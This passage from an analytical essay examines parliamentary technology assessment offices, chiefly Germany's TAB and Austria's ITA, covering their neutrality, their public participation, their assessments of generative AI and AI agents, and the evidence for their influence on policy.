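In his 2026 article, Grunwald concedes that nobody can strictly separate facts from values, especially on subjects as political as nuclear energy or genetic engineering. He argues that an office should instead disclose its assumptions and value judgements, and let readers trace each step from the evidence to the result. This is a reasonable standard because a member who rejects an assumption can see what changes without it, but it works less well for questions that nobody thought to ask.

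Grunwald also makes room for an exception, citing Delvenne and Parotte's argument that technology assessment cannot stay neutral when democracy is under pressure and must then advocate for it. TAB would find this difficult because all the parties have to agree on its programme, and a party that other members accuse of undermining democracy would have good reason to withhold its consent. Grunwald reports that the rise of populist parties has not harmed TAB so far, so nobody knows how it would handle such a conflict.

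Much of the dispute comes from using "neutrality" to mean both fairness between parties and freedom from values. Rules such as TAB's consensus requirement help an office be fair between parties, but Delvenne and Parotte are right that it cannot do without values altogether.

### Do offices move towards participation?

In a 2011 article that Ganzevles and colleagues discuss, Delvenne and two co-authors wrote that technology assessment offices were following a common path, from supposedly objective analysis towards more openness to different views and to uncertainty, with some offices farther along than others.

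Germany and Austria offer some support for this. The politicians who once kept TAB away from the public now want it to communicate more, and the office has expanded its public services. TAB's entry in EPTA's comparative table proposes gradually making parliamentary assessment more of a forum for public deliberation. The sociologist Stefan Böschen wanted to go further, arguing in *Wissen für das Parlament* (Grunwald, Revermann and Sauter, 2012), a collection marking TAB's first twenty years, that the office should advise an "extended parliament" that includes society at large. In Austria, ITA set up a public relations unit and involved citizens in its projects. Most of the change at TAB, however, has been in explaining finished reports to more people rather than letting them help write the reports.

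Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez expect national politics to matter more. Where many parties share power, as in Denmark and the Netherlands, an assessment has many potential users, which should favour interactive offices. Where one party or a small coalition usually has a stable majority, as in Britain and Germany, they expect instrumental ones. The pattern fits most of the eight offices they studied, but not Flanders, which had many parties and, by their own classification, an instrumental office. Eight cases are also too few to separate the effect of the party system from that of a long tradition of public debate.

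Attempts to introduce technology assessment in new countries also point to national differences. *Seeing Technology Assessment with New Eyes* describes how the Bulgarian foundation ARC Fund, a PACITA partner, preferred the government to parliament as a client because it thought that the government largely ran political decision-making and that members of parliament had little interest in anything beyond the next election. *Cosmopolitan technology assessment* (2021) follows PACITA's efforts in Portugal and the Czech Republic, using 39 interviews and four years of observation by two researchers who had worked in the project. In Portugal, the effort to set up an institution came with a rather instrumental idea of evidence for policymakers. The Czech organisation that took up technology assessment paid less attention to technology's harmful effects. When PACITA failed to create new institutions,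 its members turned to spreading knowledge and methods from existing ones.

Participation has not grown steadily even in the countries that pioneered it. Political enthusiasm grew in the 1990s, but around 2000 politicians began asking for evidence that involving citizens improved policy, according to van Est and colleagues. A decade later the Danish parliament ended its support for the board that had invented the lay consensus conference. Offices have learned participatory methods from one another, but whether they keep using them seems to depend mostly on domestic politics.

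## How have the offices assessed AI, and what influence do they have?

Generative AI reached every parliament at about the same time, and EPTA made it the theme of its 2024 joint report. Nineteen members contributed, and the report includes chapters on all five countries whose offices are compared above. The Norwegian Board of Technology, which held the presidency, coordinated the work and wrote a summary for policymakers. EPTA released the report just before the annual conference in Oslo on 21 October (EPTA, 2024).

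### The joint report of 2024

For EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2024), each office answered the same three sets of questions, on AI in political campaigns and public debate, AI in parliaments and public services, and democratic control of the technology. For each topic, the offices reported what was happening in their country, what the government or parliament had done about it, and whether they had studied it themselves.

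By autumn 2024 the offices had seen isolated attempts to influence elections with AI, but no systematic use and no lasting effect on any election. In April 2024, for example, the Danish People's Party posted a fake video of the prime minister announcing that Denmark would abolish Christmas and Easter as public holidays. EPTA's members thought it too early to call the fears exaggerated, because AI-generated material circulates in closed chat groups where it is hard to measure. They also warned that too much talk of disinformation can damage people's trust in reliable information.

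In parliaments and public services, most uses were still simple ones, such as transcription and chatbots. Hardly any government let AI make decisions about people. France had gone further than most by using a language model to summarise proposed amendments to bills and assign them to the right committee and ministry. This took 15 minutes with the model, compared with six to ten hours for one person. The Austrian employment service had a chatbot that gave young adults different career advice depending on their sex. Rules also varied. Under the Luxembourg parliament's charter, replacing staff should never be the main reason for using AI, while the Dutch government in principle did not allow its public sector to use ChatGPT.

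The offices' main worry about democratic control was that a handful of companies, most of them American, had the skills, data and computing power to build leading models. Many countries were buying supercomputers or training models in their own languages. The summary also claims that energy, communications and water systems that rely on AI will largely have to use domestically controlled models for security reasons. This would be very expensive for a small country, and the summary does not estimate the cost or address whether such models would be good enough.

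A collection like this works well as a catalogue. A Greek member of parliament can learn from it that Spain has set up an agency to supervise AI, and then ask the Spanish how well it is working. The collection is much weaker as evidence of what works. Seven Danish parties promised to label all deepfakes and not to make any of politicians without their consent, but nobody checked whether this made Danish campaigns any cleaner. Two large Swiss parties stayed out of a similar agreement. The French time saving is reported without an error rate. The offices could also report only what had come to light. The Austrian chapter, written before the country's election was over, cites only a few newspaper articles with hints of AI use.

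The report describes AI as it stood in 2024, when GPT-4 was the obvious example of a leading model and most of the discussion was about chatbots and fake videos. EPTA's joint reports have since covered energy and urban mobility, so more recent assessments of AI have to come from the individual offices.

### What individual offices have done

In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, the Austrian institute, ITA, gave parliament a short assessment of how generative AI might affect politics and advised members to take up the subject. Parliament commissioned a full study the following spring, which became ITA's largest on AI. ITA's *Generative AI and Democracy* dates the project from March 2024 to January 2025. The researchers first examined the state of the technology and its opportunities, then the risks and ways of dealing with them. An advisory group of members of parliament discussed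 their interim report in July 2024.

The final report, *Generative KI und Demokratie* (Nentwich, Bettin and colleagues, 2025), is dated January 2025, three months after the original deadline. ITA announced its publication in March. ITA's *Generative AI* (2025) lists proposals including fact-checking, labels on AI-generated content, a code of conduct for AI in politics, a parliamentary commission of inquiry and nationwide citizens' forums. The report also proposes a general ban on using AI for political microtargeting, which means sending tailored messages to different groups of voters.

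The proposed ban is a recommendation, which goes further than the policy options that TAB writes for the Bundestag. It is also awkward for the parties in parliament, which would have to pass the ban and would lose a campaigning tool. In its published accounts, ITA mentions that the interim report was discussed and that the final report appeared on parliament's website, but does not say whether members took up any of the proposals.

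TAB has spread its AI work over many smaller subjects. Its activity report for 2024 and 2025 (TAB 2026) includes a short study of deepfakes, which covers possible legal gaps and what software developers, the state and civil society could do. TAB presented it to the research committee in December 2025. Another short study examines whether public employers should analyse staff data to plan recruitment and training. It advises them to set transparent criteria and involve staff councils early, partly because an algorithm may discriminate. This study was on the committee's agenda in March 2026 (Bundestag 2026).

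Larger projects take longer. EPTA's *Biotechnology and artificial intelligence* lists a TAB project, running from September 2024 to April 2026, on whether research that combines the two fields could help someone make biological weapons.

In June 2026 the research committee approved a project on the potential and risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks instead of only producing text or images. According to TAB, the work programme for 2026 and 2027 also covers AI in health care, culture and the media, and the drafting of laws that computers can process.

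The American GAO is an audit body, so it can check whether government agencies have complied with requirements, which neither ITA nor TAB does. In September 2024 it found that federal agencies had met the 13 requirements it checked from President Biden's executive order on AI. An audit gives a legislature firmer knowledge of what the executive has done than a study of possible futures can, but it goes out of date just as easily, as this one did when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

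| Work on AI | Client | Form | Timing | Response on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITA, generative AI and democracy | Austrian parliament | Full study with proposals | March 2024 to January 2025 | Members discussed the interim report |
| ITA, AI agents | Austrian parliament | Six-page brief | May 2025 | – |
| TAB, deepfakes | Research committee | Short study | Presented December 2025 | Presentation in committee |
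| TAB, biotechnology and AI | Research committee | Full project | September 2024 to April 2026 | – |
| TAB, AI agents | Research committee | Not announced | Approved June 2026 | – |

### Keeping up with the technology

ITA's final report on generative AI came out more than two years after ChatGPT. It identified the slowness of regulation compared with the technology as one of the main difficulties for Austria and Europe. If a parliament waits for a study before it starts to legislate, the time the study takes adds to the delay.

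Two offices can assess the same technology at very different times. ITA's *KI-Agenten* (2025), written with ITAS, explained to Austrian members in six pages that AI agents can plan, use software tools and pursue a goal without close human supervision. The Bundestag's committee approved TAB's project on agents 13 months later, in a programme whose projects will run one after another until the end of 2027. The results on agents may therefore arrive after people have used them daily for years. German members already had a TAB topic profile of about ten pages on "large action models", a type of agent that operates websites and programs for its user.

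Only part of the delay comes from the research. A new subject has to wait for the next round of topics, and TAB then has to invite bids for the expert reports it needs. Elections add to the delay. After the early election of 2025, the research committee did not meet in its new form until May, and the rapporteurs resumed their monthly meetings only in September. They then had to deal with a number of finished reports that had been waiting for parliament.

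TAB has responded mainly by writing shorter reports. Grunwald recalls that reports of several hundred pages were normal in the early days, and as late as 2023 TAB published five reports totalling 1,000 pages. The first study in its short format, TA-Kompakt, appeared in January 2025 and covered nuclear fusion. TAB describes the format as reduced in scope and depth. In 2024 and 2025 TAB completed eight full projects and six short studies, but the programme approved in June 2026 has three full projects and nine short studies.

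This is a big change, but it probably helps less with speed than one would expect from the page counts. A short study still has to go through topic selection, and the committee still has to accept it. The format does clearly let a small staff cover more subjects.

Austria relies more on monitoring. ITA and ITAS write short briefs on new subjects for parliament and revise them as things change, so that members need not commission a new study each time. ITA published *Generative Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023) in May 2023 and updated it in November 2024. The May 2026 edition of *Foresight und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (Fischer, Frey and colleagues, 2026) adds six new topics and updates older ones, including generative AI and democracy. Monitoring suits AI better than a single large report does, but a year and a half between versions is still a long time in this field, and a six-page brief leaves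 little room for original research.

Long studies still make sense for questions that change slowly. If German law does not protect someone whose face appears in a deepfake, the gap remains whichever model produced the video. A statement about how easily people can spot deepfakes, however, may be wrong within a year. An office could put such claims in a frequently updated brief and use the long study for law, institutions and conflicts of interest.

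The offices are also trying out AI in their own work. TAB has tested generative tools since 2024, for example to find signs of new trends in large collections of text. Such tools may reduce the time spent reading, but they don't change the committee's schedule. In 2025, TAB published guidelines for their use. When its staff discussed the guidelines with members of parliament, the conversation was largely about scientific integrity and independent, non-partisan judgement.

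### Do the reports change anything?

A report can directly affect what parliament or the government does, or it can slowly change what members know and think. The direct effects are easier to check, and Grunwald gives three German examples.

The best example is nanotechnology. In 2003, after a TAB study, the research committee got the Bundestag to call on the government to promote research into whether nanomaterials damage people's health. A direct link between the study and the call is plausible, since the committee was TAB's client. But Grunwald does not say what the government did next, so the example does not show whether the call led to a research programme.

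According to Grunwald, the 2011 blackout study led to a critical review of the civil protection services concerned and to measures to protect the public and the infrastructure. He does not name the measures, so it is hard to judge how many the authorities would have taken anyway.

Grunwald's third example is the weakest. TAB had studied the effects of changing the clocks twice a year, and the German Christian Democrats passed the study to the European Parliament through their European alliance, the European People's Party. Grunwald writes that the study led in 2019 to the abolition of summer time, subject to an agreement among the member states. The European Parliament did vote that year to end the clock changes, but it cannot make such a law without the governments. They have not agreed, and Europeans still change their clocks. The European Commission had already proposed the change in 2018,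 after a public consultation that drew 4.6 million replies. TAB's study may have persuaded some members, but it was at most one of several influences on the vote.

In Austria, ITA briefed parliament on deepfakes in 2018. Parliament later asked the government for a plan, and a working group led by the interior ministry delivered one in 2022. ITA's own researchers give this account in EPTA's 2024 report. Deepfakes also became far better known between the briefing and the plan, so the ministry had other reasons to act. ITA's 2023 advice on generative AI had a more obvious result, though the result was commissioned work for ITA itself.

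Grunwald thinks most of TAB's studies influence policy indirectly. Parties have no position yet on a new technology, and a report can help them form one. Members have used TAB reports as source material for plenary debates, for instance on food waste and data mining. Ministries, public authorities and research funders also read them. According to TAB's activity report, the office's work on recycled materials contributed to the government's discussions of a national strategy for the circular economy, and a study of cyberattacks on the food supply led to talks with federal and state authorities.

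These are all signs that people read the reports, but it is much harder to show that the reports changed anyone's mind. A member who quotes a report in a debate may have been looking for support for a view the party already held. Quoting it still has some value, because the other side can check the quotation against a text that all parties commissioned.

TAB's website had about 50,000 visitors in 2024 and more than 75,000 in 2025. Newspapers and specialist websites mentioned TAB more than 100 times across the two years. AI and digitalisation were the most popular subjects among its most requested publications. The figures do not show how many visitors were members of the Bundestag, and TAB concedes that they cannot measure how closely anyone engaged with the contents.

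Grunwald acknowledges that TAB's influence is limited. Few people outside parliament notice its work, and members have many other demands on their attention. High turnover at elections makes influence that builds slowly especially easy to lose, since a member who has spent three years learning to trust TAB's reports may not return. In 2025 TAB introduced itself at the new committee's second meeting, in early June, but held no larger events in the Bundestag all year.

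Almost everything known about these German and Austrian effects comes from the offices themselves. The Bundestag's research committee published a report on its experience with TAB in 2002, but the committee is TAB's client, not an independent evaluator. The unanimous renewal of TAB's contract in 2023 is somewhat better evidence, because parties that disagree about most things all thought the office worth keeping. They could, however, value its information without ever voting differently because of it. Even a good outside evaluation may have little political effect, as the Flemish institute found.

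One way to measure TAB's influence would be to compare the topics it examines with those it turns down. Of about 50 proposals from members in 2026, the committee chose 12 for studies and six for short briefs, leaving more than 30 that TAB will not examine. If the chosen topics later led to more motions, better-informed debates or more changes in bills than the others, that would be some evidence that the studies made a difference. The comparison would probably overstate TAB's influence, though, because the committee tends to choose the topics on which parliament is most likely to act anyway.
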